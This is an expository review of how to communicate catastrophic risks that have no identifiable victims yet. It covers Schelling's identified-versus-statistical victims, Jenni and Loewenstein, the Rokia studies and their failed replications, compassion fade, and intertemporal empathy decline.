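# Communicating catastrophic risks that have no identifiable victims yet

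## What does a warning lack when nobody has been harmed yet?

Risk communication means telling people about dangers so that they can judge them and act on them. Most of it deals with harms that have a long record, such as smoking, road accidents or a river that floods every few years. A smaller part deals with catastrophes that few people alive have seen, or that have never happened, such as a large asteroid impact, a pandemic worse than any in memory, or the crossing of a climate tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in a self-sustaining and often irreversible way. These are prospective risks, meaning that they may cause harm later but have not yet harmed anyone. Charities and journalists usually win attention for a problem by showing a person who suffers from it, but someone warning of a prospective risk has no such person to show.

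The American economist Thomas Schelling described the difficulty in 1968. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and predicted that the post office would fill up with small change for her. Then he imagined a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and preventable deaths would rise slightly. He thought few readers would shed a tear or write a cheque. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) gives a real case. In 1987 eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure was trapped in a well for 58 hours, and her family received over $700,000 in donations in the months after her rescue.

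Schelling's girl is an identified victim, a particular person who is already in need, even if we know nothing else about her. The patients in Massachusetts are statistical victims, people we expect to be harmed but cannot single out. The identifiable-victim effect is the reported tendency to give more to an identified victim than to statistical victims in equal need. Psychologists still disagree about its size and reliability.

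Schelling did not think it foolish to spend more on saving a known person than on preventing deaths among unknown people. In an example retold on the economics site Econlib, a community spends millions to save someone trapped in a mine but won't spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. Schelling's answer was that the community is buying two different things, since abandoning a known person in distress is not the same as accepting a small risk on the road. Philosophers have disagreed about this. Jenni and Loewenstein cite Douglas MacLean, who thinks such rescues make no sense even as a way of reducing risk, and Allan Gibbard, who thinks it is immoral to stand by when we could save an identifiable life.

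### Three kinds of absence

Schelling's girl is already ill, she is the one who will die, and she is alive, so a newspaper can print her picture. A prospective risk may lack any of these features, because the event may not have happened yet, the victims may not have been determined, or they may not have been born. Some risks lack only one or two of them.

Before an asteroid hits, whether its victims are determined depends a good deal on what astronomers know. If they have found no object on a collision course, the victims could be anyone. If they have found one and can predict where and when it will hit, the people living there come close to being an identified group, although they can still leave. Whether the victims have been born yet depends on the date of the impact, and the largest impacts are probably a very long way off. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, uses a one-in-a-million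 chance each year, which adds up to roughly 5 per cent over 50,000 years, and nearly everybody exposed to that risk has yet to be born.

A warning about the next pandemic lacks both an event and determined victims, because the pandemic has not begun and chance will settle whom it kills. But if it comes within ten years, almost all the people it kills are alive today. A health official can also show photographs from 1918 or 2020, though the people in them are victims of earlier pandemics.

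A climate tipping point can lack all three. An ice sheet may pass the point of no return in one decade and go on raising the sea for centuries, so the decisive event can be over, perhaps unnoticed, before most of the people it harms are born. Climate change already has victims, including people killed by floods and heatwaves, but they were not harmed by a threshold that has yet to be crossed.

Economists call a judgement ex ante if we make it before it is settled who is harmed, and ex post if we make it afterwards. Warnings of prospective risks are always ex ante. Jenni and Loewenstein observe that ex post, people focus on responsibility and blame and find it hard to weigh costs against benefits, while ex ante they weigh them with few qualms.

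### Ten thousand expected deaths and ten miners

Suppose a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number who would die, so 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 a year. The chance of avoiding such a disaster is 0.99 in one year and 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, over 30 years. The chance of at least one in 30 years is therefore about 26 per cent.

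Those figures are alarming, but the most likely number of deaths over the whole thirty years is zero. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, makes the same point about nuclear war and asteroids, and argues that expected deaths should guide us. But a warning based on expected deaths cannot include a photograph of a victim.

Suppose ten miners are trapped underground. The company has a list of their names, their families are waiting at the gate, and a rescue team could reach them within days. *Murdering Statistical Lives* (Linnerooth, 1982) also uses a trapped coal miner as an example of someone the public would sooner save than people who would die in road accidents or of cancer. In expectation, the disaster puts a thousand times as many lives at stake every year as the mine does.

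Jenni and Loewenstein list four differences that could explain why the miners would get the money. First, the miners' plight is vivid. Second, their deaths are certain if nobody acts, and people tend to treat a sure loss as worse than an uncertain one of the same expected size. Most would rather take an even chance of losing $100 than hand over $50. Third, all ten miners in the group would die, whereas if the disaster picked its million victims at random from eight billion people, each person's yearly risk would be about one in 800,000. A plane crash changes the proportion in a similar way, from 120 likely deaths among the millions who fly to 120 deaths among the 120 on board. Fourth, we judge the miners' case after the accident has happened. In Jenni and Loewenstein's two studies, the proportion of the group at risk mattered most.

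The two cases can also have equal expected benefits. A programme that lowers the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent would save ten expected lives a year, as many as the mine rescue. But the rescue, if it works, leaves ten survivors who can be identified, while the programme makes a difference in only one year out of 100,000. Even afterwards, a sceptical treasurer could fairly say that nothing had happened, and nobody could name the people the programme had saved.

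People react much more strongly to an event that kills 100 at once than to a risk that kills 10 a year for ten years, according to *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal road crashes increased. Those Americans had watched the attacks happen, and a warning about a disaster that has not yet occurred lacks such an event.

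### What comes to mind

The availability heuristic means judging how likely an event is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008), writing about global risks, introduces it with a standard puzzle about whether an English word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Words that begin with R are easier to think of, so people tend to choose the first position, but the third is more common. People judge dangers in a similar way. Rendall cites estimates from the 1990s and 2000s that an average American was about as likely to die from an asteroid impact as in a plane crash, because impacts are far rarer but one could kill most of the world's population. People still fear the plane more because they have heard of plane crashes.

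Compassion fade is the reported fall in sympathy or giving per person as the number of victims rises. It is separate from identification, because ten named miners are all identified but may still attract less concern per person than one would. Psychophysical numbing is a closely related decline in sensitivity to each further death. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), people judged that saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk overall. Rendall reports a related result in which people rated a war with eight times the death toll of another as only twice the size. That ratio shouldn't be assumed to hold at larger scales, but if it did, a million deaths would seem only ten times as bad as a thousand.

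Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a message is. It differs from identification, though people often confuse the two because the girl in the well was both vivid and identified. A character in a disaster film is vivid but doesn't exist, while "patient 14" on a hospital list is a real, identified person whom we can't picture.

A person who warns of a prospective risk can make it vivid but can't point to a victim. A novel or film may produce narrative transportation, a reader's or viewer's absorption in a story, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Officials may hold a tabletop exercise, a meeting in which they talk through their decisions in an invented emergency. But detail can mislead, because people sometimes commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed combination of events more likely than one of its parts alone. "A flu virus escapes from a pig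 farm next spring and kills a million people" can strike a reader as more probable than "a pandemic kills a million people next year", even though the first is only one way the second could happen.

### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, combines several of these tendencies to explain why societies neglect rare catastrophes. He made the argument in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) and in a public lecture of the same title at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more until the resource is ruined. Overuse of a pasture or a fishery usually becomes visible gradually, as catches shrink and prices rise, so a society may learn from this and organise itself in time. In an early use of the title phrase, Wiener (2005, *Book Reviews*)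 pointed out that some catastrophes may instead come as one sudden event, with no sign of slowly worsening scarcity and little or no chance to respond.

Wiener names three reasons people neglect catastrophic risks. The first is unavailability, meaning that no experience calls the danger to mind. The second is mass numbing, the dulling effect of very large numbers. The third is underdeterrence, because the threat of a lawsuit or a prison sentence makes people careful only if somebody will be left to impose the penalty and somebody left to bear it. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a discussion of AI liability on the forum LessWrong, adds that harm well short of extinction could bankrupt the companies that caused it. Wiener concludes that our inability to learn from experience is a stronger reason to act in advance than uncertainty is. He also expects experts to be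 more worried than the public, which is unusual.

In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on policy for AI or biotechnology, and several of them thought that better systems come only after a disaster of some size. The sample was small and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so it shows what insiders believe and not much more. Years without a disaster may also make warnings less effective. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes experiments in which warnings worked less well on people who had already taken a rare risk and come away safe. Everyone alive has similarly lived with the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact and come to no harm. Rendall gives the example of NASA officials who grew more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle with each successful flight, until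 the Challenger disaster.

But Wiener himself noted in 2005 that people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare, dreaded ones, and Livermore thinks the overall effect of these psychological tendencies is ambiguous, partly because films make some catastrophes so easy to imagine. The review *High impact low probability events* suggests that people neglect rare dangers until a vivid disaster occurs, then overestimate similar ones, which could explain both neglect and overstatement. That seems right for floods and terrorist attacks, but it doesn't fit nuclear war. Hardly anyone has experienced one, yet Rendall cites two online surveys from 2018 in which Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent.

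### Feeling, judging and acting

People can think a catastrophe likely and still do little about it. According to Rendall, two scholars at the University of New Hampshire found in the 1980s that 44 per cent of their students thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war before 2000. Over half of the students took part in social or political causes, but only 12 per cent took part in any that directly concerned the nuclear threat. When other researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it belonged to the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were happening now.

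Three outcomes need separate measurement: feelings, such as fear, worry and sympathy; judged likelihood, which together with judged seriousness makes up risk perception; and action, such as what people give, buy, vote for or prepare. A film may frighten its audience, or an appeal may raise money, without changing anyone's estimate of the odds. Researchers mostly measure feelings and judged likelihood by questionnaire. They often ask about intentions too, but a stated intention to give is weaker evidence of action than a gift.

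What we can learn from a study also depends on its design. In a randomised experiment, chance decides which participants get which message, so half might read about the ten miners and half about the 10,000 expected deaths. Because only chance separates the two groups, a difference in their donations too large for chance to explain must come from the messages. A before-and-after survey asks people the same questions before and after an event, such as a film's release. Without a comparison group, we cannot rule out that the week's news changed their minds, and people who choose to see a disaster film may differ from those who don't.

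Preregistration means that researchers publicly record their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they see the data. Otherwise they can try several analyses and publish the one that worked, perhaps without fully realizing it.

Effect sizes put results on a common scale. One measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the typical spread of individuals around the average. If readers of the miners' story give $3.00 on average, the others give $2.50, and the standard deviation is $2.50, then d is 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the data are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group only about 56 per cent of the time.

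The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, such as how absorbed viewers were in a film and how worried they felt afterwards. Its square is the share of the variation in one that is associated with the other, so an r of 0.1 corresponds to 1 per cent. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 is equivalent to an r of about 0.1. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.2.

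## How strong is the preference for identified victims, and has it been replicated?

Schelling offered no experimental evidence for his prediction about the girl and the hospitals, and almost thirty years passed before anyone tested it systematically. The early tests, each with between 76 and 247 people, mostly supported his prediction, but most of the larger studies from the past ten years have not.

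### Four possible causes

In 1997 Jenni and Loewenstein tested which of the four differences they had listed between identified and statistical victims made people care more. In their first study, which did not involve donations, 127 people, mostly students, read pairs of short scenarios about accidents and other risks. The scenarios in each pair were meant to differ in only one respect. Eighty-six people rated the importance of each scenario separately, while 41 saw both together and either picked the more important one or called them equal.

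Vividness made no difference. In one pair of scenarios, a road accident victim needed a helicopter rescue and was either "a person" or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Eight raters scored the secretary higher, 13 scored the anonymous victim higher, and 64 scored the two the same. Certainty had slightly more effect. Twenty-six raters thought it more important to prevent ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt than to prevent an uncertain number that would probably be about ten, and six thought the reverse. But this preference nearly disappeared when people saw the two cases side by side, and in a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, uncertainty about the death toll had no significant effect.

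The proposed cause that held up was the share of the endangered group that a programme can save. One road-safety programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a single interchange, and another would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Forty-four raters put the interchange first and 13 put the national programme first. Among people who compared the two directly, the margin was 21 to 3, so they seem to have kept the preference on reflection. At the airport, people gave higher priority to saving two pedestrians a year when the two were half the deaths at an intersection than when they were two of 1,700 road deaths in Pennsylvania. This second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work. Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether this share explained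 the whole identifiable-victim effect, though they conceded that a programme that saves 25 out of 25 may simply look more effective.

They also compared acting before a harm with acting after it, which matters for prospective risks. In one scenario a pesticide had already poisoned somebody, and in the other it was about to poison a camper. Raters thought it more important to save the camper, by 24 to 12, but perhaps only because the authorities could simply decide not to spray. The second study removed that easy solution by using a hiker who had either reached a poisoned spring yesterday or would reach it tomorrow, and people gave the two cases about the same priority.

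In every version, though, one particular person was in danger. Of the three things a prospective risk can lack, these scenarios lacked only the event, since the victim was already determined. People seem quite willing to act before a harm occurs when they know that a particular person will suffer it.

### A family already chosen

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, told people nothing about the victim and varied only whether the victim had already been determined. They worried that any detail about a person, even a name, might itself create sympathy.

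Their first experiment was a game with 76 students, who came to the laboratory in groups of ten. Each student started with $10 in paper tokens, and half of them then drew a card that made them lose it all. Each student who kept the money drew the number of one loser and could share the $10 with that person, but never found out who it was. They drew the number just before deciding how much to give in some sessions, and just after in others. Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, and those who had not yet drawn one gave $2.12 (a d of about 0.6). Nearly the same proportion gave something in both versions (85 and 81 per cent), so the difference was in how much they gave.

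In the second experiment, the researchers paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses with the families who will live in them. The letter described four real families on the waiting list, without names. In one version the charity had already decided which family would get the next house, though readers were not told which, and in the other it had yet to decide. When the charity had decided, people gave $2.93 on average and 70 per cent gave something. When it had not, they gave $2.33 on average and 57 per cent gave something. The difference in average donations was a d of about 0.26. A separate group of 42 students read the letters and thought the charity equally trustworthy and the family equally needy in both versions.

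A warning about the next pandemic lacks a victim who is already determined, and these two experiments come closest to testing how much that matters. Small and Loewenstein kept vividness constant and changed only whether the victim had already been chosen. People gave the charity about a fifth less when the victim had not been chosen yet.

These experiments still only loosely match a catastrophe that hasn't happened. All four families already needed a house and the losers in the game had already lost their tokens, so the uncertainty was about who would receive help, whereas before a pandemic starts it is about who will be harmed. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions to one version of the game, so one unusually generous session could have skewed an average, and the housing result only just reached p = 0.05. They also didn't find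 out why people gave more. The 42 students reported about the same sympathy and sense of responsibility whichever letter they had read.

### One child or eight

A catastrophe has many victims, so it matters whether identification works for groups. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to read about a sick child, or eight sick children, who would die unless somebody raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The sum was the same for one child as for eight. Students then stated how much they would give, but didn't have to pay. Their average answers, in shekels, depended on what they knew about the children:

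| What students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only the illness | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identification raised the stated gift for a single child but not for the group. For the single child, only the full set of details with a picture made a significant difference. Each cell of the table is based on about 30 students, whose answers varied greatly. This may be why knowing a child's age seemed to lower the gift.

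A second study with 112 students followed the same pattern. They offered 53 shekels for one identified child and 36 for one unidentified child, but 30 for eight identified children and 45 for eight unidentified ones. They also felt more worried, upset and sad about the single identified child, rating these feelings 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the single unidentified child. Their sympathy and compassion for the two did not differ significantly.

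In the third study, 78 students could give away real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. They gave 6.37 shekels on average for one identified child and 3.22 for eight. All the children in this study were identified, so the real-money result is evidence only about one victim against several. Kogut and Ritov tested the effect of identification itself only by asking people how much they would give.

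### Rokia and the eleven million

In the best-known experiments on this preference, the victim was Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills for a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some saw Rokia's picture and a short description of her poverty. Others read statistics, for instance that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food aid immediately. Those shown Rokia gave $2.83 on average and those given statistics gave $1.17, a large effect (d of nearly 0.9).

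Another part of the sample first read a short lesson about the identifiable-victim effect, with baby Jessica as the example, and then gave Rokia $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson removed the inconsistency only by reducing what people gave Rokia. In a second experiment, with 99 people, rewording the lesson made no difference.

The third experiment, with 159 people, is more relevant to warnings, because a warning about a catastrophe usually contains numbers. People gave on average $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 after reading the statistics alone, and $1.43 when the letter had both. In a fourth experiment, 165 people read the appeal after either solving arithmetic problems or writing down their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than the others, but the exercise made no difference to gifts for the statistical victims.

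Small and colleagues think sympathy drives the effect and calculation dampens it. Their evidence on feelings is weaker than their evidence on donations. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. However, feelings and donations were most closely related among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (r = 0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups).

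The two letters also differed in many ways. One was about a girl in Mali, with a photograph and a promise that the money would go to her. The other was about large numbers of people in four other countries, with no such promise. It's hard to know how much of the $1.66 gap came from identification, and how much from the photograph or from a sense that $5 could help one girl but not 11 million people.

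### Compassion fade

Other studies have varied the number of victims instead. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, describe a study by Västfjäll and colleagues in which people gave less to Rokia and a boy called Moussa together than to Rokia alone. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) pooled 41 such studies with 13,259 participants and found that people intended to help larger groups less, and did help them less. People also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would achieve less, but their empathetic concern did not fall significantly. If that's right, "compassion fade" is a slightly misleading name for the effect, since people may feel as much concern for many victims as for one and still give less.

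*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* tested this idea with animals instead of people. Compassion faded among participants who did not think of themselves as environmentalists, but not among those who did. A campaigner who tests an appeal on colleagues, who probably see themselves as environmentalists, could therefore easily miss the problem.

The term "compassion fade" covers two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The stronger claim is that people give less in total to a group than to one person. The weaker claim is that the total does not rise in proportion to the number of victims, so each victim gets less. In the table above, the students who knew only about the illness offered 47 shekels for one child and 44 for eight. The total barely changed, but the amount per child fell to under six shekels.

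### The larger studies

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles on the identifiable-victim effect. The average correlation between identification and helping was r = 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1, which is half the conventional threshold for a small effect. Results varied more than chance would explain. Appeals with a single identified victim did better than the comparison appeals (r = 0.10), while appeals with an identified group did slightly worse (r = −0.09).

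The early experiments had too few participants to detect an effect that small reliably. Detecting a d of 0.1 with 80 per cent probability takes nearly 1,600 people in each group, and the first Rokia experiment had about 30. With groups of 30, a difference is significant only if the measured d is above roughly 0.5. If the true effect were 0.1, every significant result from a study of that size would overstate it at least fivefold. Journals also tend to prefer significant results, so the published studies are an unrepresentative selection of those that researchers ran, a problem known as publication bias.

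Lee and Feeley found little sign of publication bias. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same data with a newer method. They found moderate evidence of publication bias and, after correcting for it, an average effect of r = 0.002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The three studies with the most statistical power had found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and an r of 0.004.

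Maier and colleagues also reran the Rokia study with hypothetical donations and found no support for the effect. They estimated that identification explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. FORRT's replication atlas, an online register of attempts to repeat published studies, lists this as the only replication of the Rokia experiments and classes it as a failure.

The other classic result failed to replicate in the same year. Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, repeated the second of the three studies on sick children, which had 112 students. They recruited 2,003 Americans through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 1,835 after preregistered exclusions. Participants read about one child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and imagined that they could donate any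 part of $5. They offered about $3 on average in every condition, and reported similar levels of distress and sympathy.

The researchers added two versions in which the children were explicitly American or Russian. Participants offered less for the Russian children than for the American ones (d = 0.24) and felt less distress about them. The experiment could therefore detect a small effect of nationality, but it showed no effect of identification.

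### Could the replications have missed it?

Defenders of the effect can object that these replications used hypothetical gifts, which Small and Loewenstein suggested in 2003 engage people less emotionally than real ones. This is a fair objection to the replication of the Rokia study, because the original participants gave real money. It is a much weaker objection to Majumder and colleagues, because the study they repeated had also used hypothetical gifts. Lee and Feeley found no significant difference in the size of the effect between real contributions and stated intentions, although 41 comparisons are not many for detecting one.

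A second defence is that Americans who do paid tasks online differ from students at the Hebrew University and may pay less attention. But the result for the Russian children suggests that the Americans paid enough attention, and Lee and Feeley found no reliable difference in the effect between students and other people, between online and face-to-face studies, or between countries.

The changes to the materials are harder to dismiss. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted the original photographs to protect the children's identities, replaced the Israeli names with American ones, and capped the gift at $5, whereas students in the original study could name any amount. Many participants chose the full $5, so the cap may have hidden differences among the more generous ones. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also argue that an effect that depends on one set of pictures would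 have little practical importance, which seems right for public warnings.

*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the statistics blog Replicability-Index, criticises the method Maier and colleagues used in their reanalysis. The method averages over several statistical models, some of which assume that the effect is exactly zero, which lowers the combined estimate. On this view, an estimate close to zero doesn't prove that the true average is close to zero. The criticism weakens the claim that r is 0.002 rather than, say, 0.03, but it doesn't support an effect as large as the one in the first Rokia experiment, because the biggest studies were already near zero before any correction. An average near zero could also combine a real preference for identified victims in some settings with the opposite preference in others. A few experiments have found the opposite preference,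 one of them when the appeal was set further in the future.

None of this work directly tests the 2003 experiments. Lee and Feeley left them out of the meta-analysis because they did not count the recipients as victims, so the reanalysis left them out too, and both failed replications were of later studies. The failures are still a reason for caution about the 2003 results, because those experiments came from the same small-sample tradition and two of the researchers who ran them also ran the Rokia study. Whether people give more once it has been settled who the victim is remains an open question. Repeating the housing appeal with a 90% chance of detecting a d of 0.26 would take a little over 600 participants, less than a third of the number who completed the study of sick children.

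### New evidence in 2026

Lee-Robbins and Adar approached the question as chart designers. For a preregistered study, they made three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One told the stories of individuals and families over photographs, another presented maps and charts, and the third was half of each. Participants could donate any part of a real $2 bonus. The final sample was 460 people, fewer than the planned 528.

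People who saw the human stories gave $1.02 on average, those who saw the charts gave $0.86, and those who saw the mixture gave $0.75. Only the gap between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. The difference between stories and charts, the comparison closest to the classic effect, was in the expected direction but could easily have been due to chance. Feelings differed little between groups. Sympathy was high in all of them, and the only hint of a difference was that the stories upset people slightly more than the charts did (3.4 against 3.1 on a five-point scale).

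The mixed video's poor result resembles that of the third Rokia experiment, in which adding statistics to the girl's picture cut donations by two fifths. Both experiments used real money. But the mixed video may have done poorly simply because it contained only half as much storytelling. Testing whether numbers weaken a story's effect would require comparing a complete story with the same story plus numbers.

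Also in July 2026, René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam released a working paper that screens the whole literature on charitable giving. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of publications in the field are replications, and that about 60 per cent of those reached the same conclusion as the original. The identifiable-victim effect failed to replicate both in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Of the papers the team could check automatically, 46 per cent contained at least one statistical error. In 13 per cent, the error changed whether a result counted as significant, and 70 per cent of those errors favoured the researchers' hypothesis.

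Some related findings did hold up. Donors give more when their gift is likely to push a campaign over its target, and when less of it goes on overheads. The evidence also supports unit asking, in which a charity asks donors what they would give to help one person before asking about the whole group.

### What may still be said of the effect

Replacing statistics with an identified victim probably raises donations very little on average, and possibly not at all. A larger effect is most plausible for a single photographed child in poverty, where Lee and Feeley thought it most reliable, but the replication using Rokia, who fits that description, found no effect.

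The weaker version of compassion fade has better support. Majumder and colleagues count their study as a failed replication, yet their participants offered about as much for one child as for eight, so the amount per child fell by nearly seven eighths. They take this as a sign that people do not match their generosity to the size of a problem. The $5 cap may explain part of the result, but the Jerusalem students did the same without a cap.

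People also seem to care whether their help will make a visible difference. That would explain why the share of the group saved was the only proposed cause to hold up in 1997, why people thought that helping a large group would achieve less, and why donors like to push a campaign over its target. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues retested the effect of the share saved in *Numbing or sensitization?*, rerunning two 1997 experiments on psychophysical numbing (4,500 lives saved out of 11,000 or out of 250,000). Majumder and colleagues cite this work as qualifying the original finding. The idea that people want to make a visible difference has more varied support than the identifiable-victim effect, but nobody has shown that it explains all these results.

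Having no victim to show is therefore probably a smaller handicap for someone warning of a future risk than Schelling's example suggests, at least for small donations. These experiments can't show whether the lack of a victim affects how likely people think a catastrophe is, because none of them measured that. People's indifference to the number of victims looks like a bigger problem. A disaster that would kill a hundred million people may attract no more money than one that would kill a million, and a tiny cut in its yearly probability gives donors very little sense of having made a difference.

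## Do people and governments do less for victims who lie in the future?

Jenni and Loewenstein's hiker was only a day away from the poisoned spring, but the victims of a prospective risk may be decades or centuries away. People often prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, a tendency called present bias. If they treat other people's suffering the same way, future victims are at a disadvantage even if names and photographs matter as little as the recent replications suggest.

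Psychologists have studied whether people feel less for future victims and give less to help them. Political scientists have studied whether voters in elections reward governments more for helping the victims of the last flood than for building defences against the next one.

### Mary in 2047

Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, asked 399 Americans to imagine a jogger called Mary who trips and breaks her ankle. Half read that this happened in 2022, the year of the study, and half that it happened in 2047. People who read about 2047 felt less distressed (d = 0.23). A second experiment, with 672 people, replaced the broken ankle with wheezing and chest tightness, again either now or 25 years ahead, and the gap in distress was similar (d = 0.28).

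The researchers call this an intertemporal empathy decline, meaning that people feel less empathy for someone who suffers in the future than for someone who suffers the same thing today. People might expect future injuries to hurt less, but when Coleman and DeSteno asked how much pain Mary was in, the answers for the two years did not differ significantly. The ratings were slightly lower for the future Mary in both experiments (d of about 0.15), so a small difference in expected pain may exist. However, a further study that asked only about pain did not find a difference either.

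Although people felt less for the future Mary, those who read about her in the second experiment agreed more strongly that we should value the lives of people not yet born equally with lives today (4.33 on a seven-point scale, against 3.81 for those who read about the present-day Mary). Thinking about any future sufferer seems to remind people that future people exist, and this outweighed their weaker distress.

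The researchers tested giving in a third experiment, with 2,448 people and a real charity, the Clean Air Task Force, which works to reduce air pollution. They told some participants that donations would help people with lung diseases today, and others that donations would help people with lung diseases 200 years from now. Participants could donate any share of $20, and on average they gave $10.50 for people today and $9.89 for people in 200 years (d = 0.09). The gap in empathy was larger (d = 0.34).

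That is a small drop for a delay of two centuries. An economist who discounted future benefits by only 1 per cent a year would value a benefit 200 years away at about 14 per cent of the same benefit today, whereas these participants gave 94 per cent as much. However, the researchers carried out the decisions of only five participants, drawn at random, so giving away the whole $20 cost a participant about four cents on average. Coleman and DeSteno calculate that lower empathy accounts for the whole gap in donations, but participants rated their empathy after deciding what to give, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match.

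Each participant in that experiment saw only one version of the appeal. In the second experiment, Coleman and DeSteno also asked whether it was better to treat three people now or 300 people in 50 years, on a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300). The average answer was 3.2, which favors the three. Some people may have doubted that the treatment would still be needed in 50 years, but the two results together suggest that an appeal for future people can do nearly as well as one for present people when it stands alone, and much worse when the two compete for the same money.

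In the fourth experiment, which had 1,179 participants, the researchers tried to close the empathy gap by having some people spend 30 seconds picturing Mary 200 years from now, including her facial expression and the sounds she made. These people felt about as much empathy for her as others felt for a present-day Mary, while those who read about the future Mary without this exercise felt less. The researchers did not measure giving this time, and they had no group that spent 30 seconds picturing the present-day Mary. If the exercise raises empathy for anyone, present or future, appeals for today's victims could use it too, and the gap would return.

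### Names at a distance

Psychologists have also studied kinds of distance between donors and victims other than time. Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018), in *How far is the suffering?*, proposed that distance reduces help for unidentified victims but not for identified ones. If this is also true of distance in time, a warning with no identified victim is at a disadvantage both because the victims are unidentified and because they are in the future.

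One study began by surveying 135 current and former students of the University of Padua, a week after the earthquake that killed 297 people in central Italy in 2016. Some read about Giovanni, a young man who had lost his home, and others read about an unnamed group of young people in the same town. People who felt more distant from the area were less willing to donate if they had read about the group, but feeling distant made no difference among those who had read about Giovanni. Actual distance from the earthquake in kilometres did not matter in either group, so some people may have said they felt distant because they did not want to give.

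The next two studies avoided this problem by assigning the distance at random. In one, 215 Israeli students read about a sick child from their neighbourhood, their town or their country, and said what they would give. In the other, 214 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned, to a seriously ill student. In the identified version, they learned the student's initials. Their average gifts, in shekels, were:

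| The ill student came from the donor's | No initials | Initials |
|---|---|---|
| Department | 8.18 | 7.88 |
| University | 7.46 | 7.89 |
| Country | 5.78 | 8.60 |

Gifts to the student fell with distance only when the student's initials were not given. The study on the sick child produced the same pattern.

The evidence is thin, however. Each figure in the table comes from about 36 people, and a study needs many more people to show that one effect depends on another than to show either effect alone. Kogut and colleagues also used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, the result with real money would not have been significant (p of about 0.08).

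Failed replications of other studies weaken the finding further. Kogut and colleagues adapted the story of the sick child from the 2005 paper whose second study Majumder and colleagues failed to replicate. Identification could still help distant victims while doing little for near ones, but three small studies are weak evidence that it helps either group when larger studies found almost no effect. None of the three varied distance in time, which Kogut and colleagues left to future research.

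In *Giving from a distance* (2013), Ein-Gar and Levontin varied how distant people were, in time or socially, from those in need. Across five studies, they measured both intentions to give time or money and actual donations. People who were close were more willing to give to a specific person, while those at a distance were more willing to give to a charitable organisation. Empathy helped to explain giving to a single person but not giving to an organisation.

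This seems at odds with the results of Kogut and colleagues, which imply that naming a victim helps most when the victim is far away. But Kogut and colleagues compared a named person with an unnamed one, while Ein-Gar and Levontin compared a person with an institution. Someone raising money to prevent the next pandemic might therefore do better to describe the organisation that will do the work than to invent a patient. That would suit future risks well, because the organisation already exists.

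### How many generations count?

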